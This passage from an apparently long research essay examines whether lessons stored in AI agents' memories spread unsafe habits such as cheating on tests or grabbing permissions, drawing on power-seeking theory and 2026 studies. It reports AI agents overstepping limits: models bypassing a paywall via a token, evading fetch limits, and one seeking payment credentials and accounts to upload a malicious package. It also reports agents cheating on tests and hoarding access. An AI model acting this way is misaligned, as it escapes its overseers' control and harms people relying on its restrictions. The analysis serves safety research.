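| Only notes written by the first agent | 39% | 32% |

Cheating earlier in the same conversation more than doubled the rate of later cheating. When a fresh agent received only written notes, the difference was seven percentage points, which chance could easily produce with 168 agents in each group. The tendency to cheat therefore carried over mainly through the full conversation, with little sign that it did so through the notes.

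Liang and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with notes usually having a stronger effect than transcripts. The two studies used different models, and the notes recorded different things. An agent that has repaired ten outdated tests has a legitimate method to write down, whereas one that has copied a forbidden shortcut may not mention it, or may describe it in a way that doesn't help with another problem. If so, harmful habits could spread more easily through notes when those habits begin as good practice.

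Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents in which no work was labelled "accepted". Cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### What reduces these effects?

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to rely too much on its memory. When Shao and colleagues described the stored strategies as references instead of rules, their coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the cases with constructed histories, the average share of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. A warning helped less in the later test, and two models gave unsafe sales responses more often with it than without it.

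Storing refusals works better, but it makes the agent refuse too many harmless tasks. Editing the memory is another option. *MemEvoBench* (2026) starts agents with deliberately misleading memories and reports that they became safer when they had a tool for modifying those memories. Editing may be harder when the memories look sound.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks retrieved memories before the agent responds. On two sets of office tasks, it caught 97% and 98% of the cases where memory led to a violation, but roughly half its warnings were false alarms. It works partly by looking for mismatched names and details, such as one patient's records in an answer to another. A lesson like "break the task into smaller steps" contains no such details, so this kind of monitor would probably miss it.

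The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists newer defences that add checks when an agent writes, retrieves or reuses a memory. Checking for malicious content would not be enough, because the notes about confirmation and test repairs were harmless in the tasks they came from. Liang and colleagues suggest recording the task, the occasion and who gave permission, and asking the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. They have not tested either measure. Notes that seemed narrow still led to unsafe actions, so developers would have to test how agents behave with such records, not just check the notes' wording.

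## Why might lessons about access and resources be unusually general?

Lessons from harmless work have made agents ask fewer questions and refuse fewer requests, but those experiments did not show a lesson leading an agent to gather access or resources for later use. The reason to expect such lessons to transfer widely is mostly theoretical. If access and resources help with almost any task, advice to secure them might too, and it would then apply to far more tasks than advice about pans or product filters.

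### Means that serve almost any end

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The main example in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. Even if its only goal were to play chess, the robot would try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost all goals.

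In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which many intelligent agents are likely to pursue means that would help with a wide range of final goals. He lists five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning and information, better technology, and more resources. Access to a folder, though not listed by name, is a means to information and often to resources.

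The items on the list are useful only under certain conditions. Survival helps an agent only if its goal extends into the future. In formal models, the value of information is the difference between the best expected results with and without it, so information that never affects a decision has no value. By the same reasoning, an administrator role has no value to an agent that never uses it.

Whether extra resources are worth acquiring also depends on how much time and effort they take to get. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If getting extra resources took no effort, it could go on acquiring them forever to check again and again that there really are 32. Bostrom adds that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may find that it isn't worth the effort. An office agent that has to wait for a colleague's approval is in the second situation, since every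 request takes time.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis for idealised agents. Such an agent moves between a fixed set of states and collects a reward in each. Its goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

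Suppose an agent is in a hallway with two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to room A. The right door leads to a corridor, from which the agent can enter room B, C or D. It stays for good in the room it enters, and cares only about how rewarding that room is. If a computer draws the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best one. The agent should go right whenever the best room is B, C or D, so

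P(right is best) = 3/4

With n rooms on the right and m on the left, the probability that the agent goes right is n/(n + m). It goes right because more of the goals it might have require going that way, not because it values the corridor itself.

The theorem itself does not need random draws. For example, a fixed set of rewards might favour the left door, with 10 in room A and 5, 3 and 1 in the others. Of the 24 ways to arrange these four numbers among the rooms, six put the 10 in room A and the other 18 put it behind the right door.

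The general proof relies on swaps. If an arrangement favours the left door, swapping the rewards of rooms A and B produces one that favours the right door. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour right as favour left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions favouring an action. They prove this for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, when one set of possible end states contains a copy of another and the two sets are suitably separate from the remaining end states.

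They also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R(s, γ) is the total reward that an optimal agent would collect from state s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. E averages over possible reward functions. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 in room A, where only one reward is available, and 3/4 in the corridor, where it can pick the best of three.

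Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of end states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score. The same reasoning suggests that optimal agents would often avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

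### From rewards to lessons

In the four-room example, the building stays the same while the goal varies. Similarly, when an agent does many different tasks in one company, the folders and permission rules stay the same while the requests change from expense reports to venue bookings. A memory system that favours lessons with the best average results across these tasks would favour advice about what many of them require, much as the theorem picks out the door that suits most reward functions.

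A simple formula shows what this depends on. Let p be the share of tasks on which a lesson helps, g the gain in success rate on those tasks, and c the loss on all the others. The lesson's average benefit is

p · g − (1 − p) · c

Suppose that "request the finance-folder role before opening this form" adds 30 percentage points on 2% of tasks and does no harm elsewhere. Its average benefit is 0.6 points. A general lesson about permissions might add only three points, but on 40% of tasks, for an average of 1.2 points. The general lesson is then better on average, even though it helps far less with any one expense report. But if it also causes needless requests that lower results by two points on each of the other 60% of tasks, the average loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, which cancels the benefit.

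These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the wording matters. "Find out which permissions the later steps need and request them first" keeps c low, because the agent makes no request when the later steps need nothing. "Secure every access you may need" applies to more tasks but probably raises c on most of them. Selection for performance should favour the first wording if needless requests lower the score. If a benchmark grants every request instantly and does not penalise needless ones, c is close to zero and the two lessons may score equally well.

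The argument also applies to information, which is on Bostrom's list too. Some of the habits that seemed to carry over between programming benchmarks, such as exploring existing code before editing it, are ways of getting information. Such advice may bring more benefit for the effort than advice to request permissions, since looking at a file rarely requires anyone's approval. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect lessons about access to be widely useful, but a memory system may have to choose between them and other widely useful lessons. Whether real memory systems select lessons by average benefit at all is a separate question.

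### Where the analogy is weak

The theorem is about optimal policies, and language-model agents are far from optimal. But a non-optimal agent can show the same tendency in the four-room example. If it picks at random among all the rooms above some threshold, or among all four if none qualifies, it also goes right three times in four, because its procedure doesn't favour any room over another.

Limited knowledge is a more serious problem. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two states. The first leads to two end states that are easy to reach. The second leads to three, but reaching either of two of them requires one particular action out of an astronomical number. The second state has more power by the formula, but an agent that has not found the rare actions can do more from the first. Likewise, an administrator role may open hundreds of folders but add little to what an agent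 can do if the agent doesn't know what is in them.

Delay can also reverse the result. Reaching B, C or D through the corridor takes one more step than reaching A. If the corridor itself has no reward and the agent discounts each step by γ, going right is best only when γ times the best of B, C and D exceeds A. With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 0.75γ, so an agent should go right about 68% of the time if γ = 0.9 but only 38% of the time if γ = 0.5. Similarly, an agent whose expense form expires in an hour has good reason to skip any request that the form doesn't require.

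Even a patient agent may do better with less power. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is still optimal with a probability of two-thirds, because the first is usually a detour. Applying for an administrator role would likewise usually be a detour for an agent that needs only the receipts folder.

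The largest difference is that experimenters usually reset a benchmark's website or simulated household after each task, so a permission the agent gained in one task doesn't carry over to the next. Suppose a role takes ten minutes to obtain and saves four minutes on each task that uses it. Obtaining the role takes more time than it saves if the environment resets after every task, but it saves time overall from the third such task onwards if the role persists.

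An agent that builds its memory from benchmark tasks can learn to "request access early", which may help within a single task, but it has no performance reason to learn to "keep the access afterwards". In a real company, permissions often last for months, so keeping them could help too. Benchmark results may therefore underestimate how useful advice to keep access would be to a deployed agent.

Another of the theorems is relevant to how much an agent gains by keeping access. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, with certainty, their power differs by at most (b − a)(1 − γ), where all rewards lie between a and b. For a patient agent, with γ near 1, the difference is close to zero. So an agent has little reason to hoard a role it can give up and reliably get back within minutes, and more reason to do so when approval is slow or unpredictable.

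### The critics' case

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines, that power or resources would be valuable to have and that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop on the way for better technology or more resources.

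Gallow then tests the thesis under an assumption that ought to favour it, that a superintelligent agent called Sia has randomly selected desires. For any two complete plans with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with the four-room result. "Go left to A" and "go right to B" are equally likely to be the better plan, but three of the four plans start by going right, so the agent's first step is more likely than not to be to the right.

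Gallow accepts this point. In one of his examples, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and taking a prize ends the game. She will probably wait on the first day, because waiting leaves all the later prizes open. Gallow therefore concedes that Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. He also concedes that she is biased towards leaving less to chance and, in many decisions, towards keeping her desires unchanged.

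He objects that having more choices is not the same as having power or staying safe. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. All else equal, Sia will probably play, because playing may lead to further choices and the safe option does not. Likewise, a bias towards more choices won't always favour more permissions, because acquiring an administrator role might lead to a security review that closes off other options.

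This is a strong objection to predicting an agent's behaviour from theory alone. For lessons about access, though, a developer can measure much of what Gallow considers unknowable. An office agent's goals are the tasks people give it, and the developer can measure how many of them stall because the agent lacks a permission, how long approval takes and how often a request was unnecessary. If few tasks stall, the case for a general lesson about access is weak in that office, even if the theory is sound.

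Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds a third claim to Gallow's two, that agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments that AI could end human control depend on this claim, but Thorstad argues that neither informal arguments nor the theorem by Turner and colleagues establishes it. He accepts that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

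Thorstad's main conclusion doesn't rule out the spread of a lesson about permissions, which can happen without anything close to catastrophe. A stored lesson may also make it easier for an agent to go from recognising that something is useful to pursuing it. Sia has to work out that waiting is worthwhile, whereas an agent that reads "secure every access you may need" already has an instruction to pursue access in its prompt. The agent may still decide against it, for the kinds of reasons that keep Thorstad from robbing banks. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it rejected the idea of infecting everyone with tumours to speed up research. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is limited evidence of how it will act, and agents with a note about skipping confirmation have approved a payment that they would otherwise have questioned.

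Two of Thorstad's other objections concern the counting behind the theorem. If a builder divides room A in the four-room example into five nearly identical rooms, there are five rooms on the left and three on the right, so by the same calculation going right is best only three times in eight. Thorstad's own example is Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent does nothing but count sheep. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers could make an agent safe by giving it a Dreamland to enter. But a sophisticated agent might see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

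The objection also applies to memory, because near-duplicate tasks can make a lesson look more general than it is. If a benchmark contains 50 versions of one task that requires a login, advice about logins will appear to help with 50 tasks. Developers could correct for this by grouping similar tasks before measuring how general a lesson is.

Thorstad also objects that rearranging rewards shows little about any actual agent. In his example, he can help an old lady cross the road, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but Thorstad isn't lucky to have his own values, because his upbringing and moral learning made them far more likely than the reverse. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of rearrangements that favour a crime without making him more likely to commit one.

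Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage power-seeking. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

The objection has less force against lessons than against the original theorem. An agent has only one set of values, so the other arrangements in the theorem's average are hypothetical. A memory system, however, receives lessons from many tasks and can use them on many others, so the average can be over tasks it actually encounters. That average should weight tasks by how often they occur, rather than giving every conceivable task equal weight.

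### When would a lesson amount to a goal?

Bostrom points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, because it prevents trouble that would interfere with their other aims. Few people would say they have a drive to file tax returns. Similarly, an agent can follow a lesson about permissions to avoid problems with its other aims, without having a drive to do so.

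*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that AI systems trained like today's most capable models could learn goals that generalise beyond their fine-tuning tasks, and could pursue those goals by seeking power. Such goals would be more deeply rooted than lessons distilled from experience. Acquiring resources could plausibly be one of them. If many training tasks require resources, training will reinforce acquiring them across those tasks, and a model might come to value resources even where they serve no purpose.

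The lessons in an agent's memory resemble this in one way, since advice that helps on many tasks has many chances to prove useful. But deleting a lesson should end a habit that came from it, while a habit that came from training should persist even with an empty memory. Both causes can also act together, since a model that already tends to acquire resources might write more lessons about them and follow those lessons more readily.

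*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by Joe Carlsmith, defines a beyond-episode goal as one that concerns what happens after the current episode, the stretch of activity over which training rewards a model for its results. The report uses the term to explain scheming, in which an AI performs well in training to gain power later. An AI that cared only about the current episode would have no such reason to prepare for later ones.

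For an agent with a memory, the natural counterpart of an episode is one task or session. A lesson can affect many sessions without being about any period longer than one. "Secure every access you may need" may shape what an agent does in June and again in September, but each time it can be read as advice about the task at hand. To count as a beyond-episode goal, the lesson would need several additions:

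- **An outcome.** The lesson would have to describe something to bring about, such as the agent having an administrator role, and not only a step to take before starting.
- **A longer horizon.** That outcome would have to matter after the current task, including in sessions that have not begun.
- **Some weight against the task.** The agent would have to be willing to give something up for it, for instance by finishing the expense report late in order to renew the role.
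- **Flexible pursuit.** If someone refused the request, the agent would have to look for other ways to reach the same outcome.

A note with all four might read, "Make sure you still have the administrator role next month, even if this delays today's work, and try another route if someone refuses." The note alone wouldn't show how an agent would act. To test that, an experimenter could give an agent the note, let it finish a task that requires no special access, and then offer it a chance to extend the role in a way that makes its next deadline harder to meet. An agent that only follows "secure access before a task" would have no reason to accept.

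Another test would be to let the agent edit its own memory and see whether it protects the note. Bostrom would expect an agent with a lasting goal to do so, because keeping the goal makes the agent more likely to achieve it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to a goal it has. If that is right, an agent with a beyond-episode goal could delete the note without being irrational. Protecting the note would then be evidence of such a goal, but deleting it would not rule one out.

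Beyond-episode goals can be legitimate. A company might ask an agent to keep its security certificates valid all year, which requires the agent to plan for later sessions and perhaps to renew its own access. This differs from hoarding because someone with the authority to do so assigned the goal, set its limits and can withdraw it. It is also very different from scheming in Carlsmith's sense.

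## Would a lesson to secure permissions early be written, retrieved and kept?

Advice about access could in theory help with many kinds of task, but an agent can learn it from experience only after its work has gone wrong for lack of access. Some of the few published lessons on the subject come from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents have to log in to apps.

### Does missing access ever hold an agent up?

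AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as email, a file system, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. An agent runs errands for a "supervisor" by writing Python code. One errand is to add up the money the supervisor has sent to roommates.

The agent has to log in, but it can easily get the passwords. *DRACO* (2026) and *PORA* (2026), papers on training agents and on deciding when they should reason for longer, print prompts that point the agent to a command listing the supervisor's account passwords. The worked example in *DRACO* shows the agent looking up the Spotify password this way. An agent with these prompts can still fail to log in, perhaps by using the wrong username, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The expense-report agent failed because a colleague didn't answer, and these prompts mention no such colleague.

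AppWorld therefore gives agents many chances to learn "log in first" and probably few to learn "ask the owner early". It also makes broad access normal. The command returns passwords for different apps, including apps that the task doesn't require, and an agent could run it at the start of every task with almost no penalty. The same habit would break the rules in an office that follows the principle of least privilege.

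Agents on the open internet run into real restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. In one, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In another, it used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. In a third, it ran commands on a server through a software flaw, and in a fourth, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

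*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* (Kanchwala) describes how Claude, without authorisation from any human, requested a token that let it query a paid dashboard and obtained aggregate vote counts. Claude did not access or change voter registration records.

This case shows that "request access first" is not always a safe lesson. Claude requested access by asking a computer system for a token, but it did not ask a person. A model that distilled a lesson from the commands alone could write "request a token before querying the dashboard", which sounds careful.

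Anthropic considers the real-world impact of its cases minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. The cases therefore show that models sometimes go around a restriction, but not how often. None of the four categories involves a distilled lesson.

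In a September 2026 assessment of four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes a model that went much further to get what it needed. Claude Mythos 5's prompt described an exercise without internet access, in which it had to find a hidden piece of information, but a misconfiguration had left the real internet open. The model set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. To register, it needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number. When that failed, it registered with an address from a free disposable email service.

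The model tried to get money, a phone number and an account only as steps towards the exercise, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. A trajectory like this one could easily yield a lesson such as "set up an email address and a way to pay before you start". However, the task was to carry out a cyberattack, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a milder example from everyday work, the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use.

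Whether such an occasion leads to a lesson depends on the memory system. Agent Workflow Memory learns only from successes, so it would store nothing from the expired expense form but could store the Georgia run, which produced the data. A system of this kind can therefore keep a workaround that succeeded but store nothing about a request that nobody answered.

### How would the lesson be worded?

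Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tested their memory system, ACE, on AppWorld. ACE keeps its lessons in a playbook of short, separately numbered entries. A Generator attempts a task, a Reflector identifies what went wrong, and a Curator adds entries for whatever the playbook lacks. DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, filled all three roles. With a playbook built from the training tasks, the agent's average over four completion scores rose from 42.4% to 59.4%, or to 57.2% if the Reflector could not see the correct solutions.

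One of the three playbook entries that Zhang, Hu and colleagues print is about failed logins. Its advice is to try the phone number as the username instead of the email address, get clean credentials from the supervisor app and check the documentation. It ends with "Do not proceed with workarounds."

So at least one memory system has distilled a lesson about access, and that lesson bans workarounds. The ban may be about accuracy rather than respect for restrictions. In AppWorld, a workaround might be to guess the answer from other data when a login fails, and the guess would often be wrong. The Reflector's instructions include an example of this kind, in which an agent identified roommates from the wording of payments instead of looking them up in the phone's contacts. An agent that read the entry in an office might still take it as a reason not to get around a locked folder, and the lesson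 would then have made it more cautious in a new setting.

The rest of the entry would transfer less well. Trying a second username is reasonable when the supervisor has offered all the credentials, but repeated login attempts on a company's real systems could look like a break-in.

The same paper includes another lesson about access, from GEPA, a method that rewrites an agent's instructions after reviewing its attempts. GEPA's instructions for AppWorld contain strategies for six kinds of task. The strategy for organising files begins with logging in to the file system with the supervisor's credentials. The other five don't mention logging in, even though compressing folders of photos presumably requires the same login.

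Both lessons amount to "log in properly", not "ask the owner" or "obtain broad access". Two examples from one benchmark can't show how often a model would write either of the other two. Agent Workflow Memory's published routines for searching a shop or a map don't involve credentials, and neither do the mathematics, science and puzzle questions on which Suzgun and colleagues tested Dynamic Cheatsheet.

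The designers' instructions also influence whether access comes up at all. Zhang, Hu and colleagues list "missing authentication" as a root cause for the Reflector to look for, so it has a reason to consider access after any failure. In their example about roommates, the corrected approach starts with logging in to the phone app. But the lesson they draw from it mentions only the need to look up identities in "the correct source app", a phrase that another printed playbook entry repeats. The lesson presumably omits the login step because it wasn't what had gone wrong. If the designers had included an example about a locked folder, the playbook might well have contained more about permissions.

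The system also affects how broadly the lesson would be worded. Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed ACE to resist what they call brevity bias, the tendency of repeated prompt optimisation to end in short, generic instructions. They cite work on writing software tests in which the optimisation kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". They think language models do better with long, detailed notes and can pick out the relevant parts themselves. An ACE entry about the expense report would therefore probably name the finance folder. ExpeL, whose designers asked for general rules, would be more likely to produce advice about permissions that applies to any task.

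The wording depends most directly on what finally worked. Suppose that the agent gets another try at the expense report and succeeds. A model comparing the two attempts could write any of these lessons:

| What the agent did on the second try | Likely lesson |
|---|---|
| Asked the folder's owner a day earlier | "Ask the owner for access before opening the form." |
| Found that an existing finance login opened the folder | "Log in to the finance system first." |
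| Obtained an administrator role | "Get the administrator role before any finance task." |

If the judge checks only whether the agent filed the report, all three attempts get the same verdict. The model that writes the lesson can recommend broad access without overgeneralising, because the agent may already have used such access.

*FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of how agents choose from a library of skills, gives reasons to think that some agents would seek broader permissions than they need. It covers ordinary requests, without an attacker. When a request involved several targets, models sometimes chose a tool that worked across many resources when they could have used a narrower tool on each target. They also sometimes treated a missing optional feature as permission to use a more powerful tool that had it. An agent that followed the first pattern and needed receipts from three folders might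 seek a role covering the whole department instead of making three separate requests.

Feedback may also favour lessons about securing permissions early. ACE can learn without correct answers because it uses signals from the environment, such as whether the code ran. An agent with too little access usually gets an error message, which a model can turn into a lesson, but having too much access causes no error. Unless someone checks the agent's permissions, nothing in its experience teaches it to limit them.

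### Which tasks would it reach, and how long would it last?

The table follows the failed expense report through each system, assuming that the agent later has to repair a database.

| System | Would the failure leave a lesson? | Would the lesson be in the prompt for the database repair? | Could it disappear later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Only if the agent also succeeded on a retry | Yes | Yes, while GPT-4 is drawing up the list |
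| AutoManual | Yes, as an unsolved error | Yes, if the repair uses the same manual | Yes, when the system merges rules |
| Agent Workflow Memory | No | No | There would be nothing to lose |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Possibly, if the curator thinks it worth keeping | Yes, while it is on the sheet | Yes, at every rewrite |
| ReasoningBank | Yes, as a pitfall | Probably not, because the requests are too different | No |
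| ACE | Probably, since the Reflector looks for missing authentication | Yes | Yes, if the system removes it as a near-duplicate |

ExpeL and ReasoningBank have opposite strengths here. In ExpeL, GPT-4 might vote "request permissions first" off the list early as a repeat of a rule about planning ahead. Most practice tasks would have nothing to do with permissions, so the rule would gain few votes to keep it on the list. But voting ends when the list is finished, and any rule still on it stays there, however many test tasks it fails to help with.

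In ReasoningBank, the lesson would be safe from the start, but it could remain unread for months if no similar request came in.

ReasoningBank's database lessons might still include a warning about permissions if a missing permission also blocked a database repair and the system wrote a new item about it. The advice would seem to have spread from finance to databases, although the agent had learned it separately in each. An experimenter could distinguish transfer from relearning by deleting the expense-report item and checking whether the agent's behaviour on databases changed.

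Dynamic Cheatsheet gives a lesson wide reach but also a high risk of being lost. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran it on AppWorld, the sheet had grown to 18,282 tokens after 60 steps, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the sheet in just 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without memory. A lesson about permissions would have had little chance of surviving that rewrite unless the model considered it one of the few most important.

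ACE avoids this because its Curator can only add entries, and an ordinary program merges them into the playbook. Each entry has counters for how often the Reflector judged it helpful or harmful after an attempt. The system also compares entries by their embeddings and removes near-duplicates. If another entry had the same troubleshooting steps as the one about failed logins but lacked its ban on workarounds, the two would look very similar, and the system might keep the one without the ban.

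### A worked example over 100 tasks

How much these differences matter is easier to see with numbers, all of them invented. Let n be the number of new tasks, r the share of them for which the lesson is in the prompt, and f the share of those on which the agent follows it. The expected number of affected tasks is

N = n · r · f

Suppose an agent faces 100 new tasks and follows the lesson 30% of the time when it sees it. If the system always includes the lesson, as ExpeL and ACE do, N = 100 × 1 × 0.3 = 30. If a similarity search retrieves it for only 10 tasks, N = 100 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3. The agent might follow retrieved lessons more often, since they fit the task better, but even if it always did, it would follow this one on only 10 tasks.

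The gap is wider for tasks unlike the original. If 20 of the 100 tasks are finance forms, the lesson that is always in the prompt affects 80 × 0.3 = 24 tasks outside finance. A similarity search would favour finance forms. If they account for eight of its 10 retrievals, the retrieved lesson affects 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 other tasks on average. In this example, the same wording affects 40 times as many tasks outside finance when it is always in the prompt.

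The risk of loss reduces the higher figure. Suppose that the system rewrites its notes after every task and the lesson has a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite. The expected number of affected tasks is then

0.3 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹) ≈ 19

instead of 30. This is still far more than three, so reaching every prompt can matter more than lasting forever.

The value of f is the hardest to estimate. In some experiments, agents did almost as well with meaningless filler as with real lessons, yet they clicked through hundreds of pages after reading a single WebShop workflow. ACE's experiments on financial documents offer a partial way to measure f, because the Generator has to list the numbers of the playbook entries it found relevant to each question. A developer could count how often an entry about access appears in these lists, although an agent may cite an entry without acting on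 it, or act on one without citing it.

A lesson can also affect a task without causing harm. On many of the 30 tasks, there may be no extra access to obtain, or the agent may ask for a permission it needs. The lesson "Find out which permissions the later steps need" could affect all 30 tasks and be useful every time.

### What works against spread?

Asking for access takes time, and a colleague who receives needless requests will eventually complain. A memory system learns from these drawbacks only if they show up in the trajectory or the verdict, which would probably reflect a missed deadline but not the colleague's annoyance.

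Requiring human approval stops the agent from obtaining a role just because a lesson recommends it. The agent can still ask, and a model may distil another lesson from a refusal. That lesson could be to accept the refusal and report the problem, or to ask someone more accommodating. The first lesson is more likely if the system records why the owner refused.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends making an agent's access to tools narrow, temporary, and easy to audit and revoke. It says an agent should work out helpful steps without assuming authority it wasn't given, and that a request for confirmation should describe the action's real effect, such as who will receive an email and what will be attached. Under these rules, a lesson to secure every possible access would achieve little, so agents would probably hoard fewer permissions.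 But they would also lack a permission they need more often, which gives them more occasions to learn to ask early.

Resets make lessons about keeping access less useful. The AppWorld instructions warn the agent that the access tokens in the worked example are no longer valid. An agent that stored a token for later would find that it no longer worked, and after a few failures a model might write a lesson against reusing old tokens.

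Developers can also train models to overreach less. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many mainstream models, given several tools that could each complete a task, chose or escalated to more privileged tools than they needed. Additional training that took privilege into account significantly reduced this. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic urges caution about applying these rates to the real world, because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

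The prompt still influences a model's behaviour after training. In versions of the Opus 4.7 incident where researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A stored lesson that recommends a kind of access without recording who approved it and for what could make an agent more likely to go ahead, because the agent would lack information that might have made it stop.

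Developers can also block actions directly. According to Rijo, Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The new tools blocked every case in its October report. Such a blocker limits what an agent can do with a bad lesson but doesn't remove the lesson from memory.

### Has anyone tested this directly?

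Several studies from 2026 measure whether agents take more access than they need. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models from four families access to tools and private data in eight sensitive domains, and scored them with fixed rules instead of a language-model judge. All seven retrieved significantly more than the user had authorised.

The specificity of the request best predicted how serious the excess access was, presumably because a vague request leaves more for the model to decide. Adding tools increased the excess, but less than proportionally, and changing the randomness of the model's output had little effect. Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore attribute the behaviour to a consistent bias in how models weigh downsides, rather than to chance. If models tend to fetch too much, the trajectories on which lessons are based will often contain more access than the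 task required.

*OverAct*, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* and *FORTIS* test which data and tools agents choose, but they are not designed to measure how a lesson from one task changes that choice on another. The experiments on memory counted completed tasks, harmful actions and skipped confirmations, but not requests for permissions or permissions kept after the work was done. None of these studies therefore measures whether a distilled lesson about access makes an agent seek more access on unrelated tasks.
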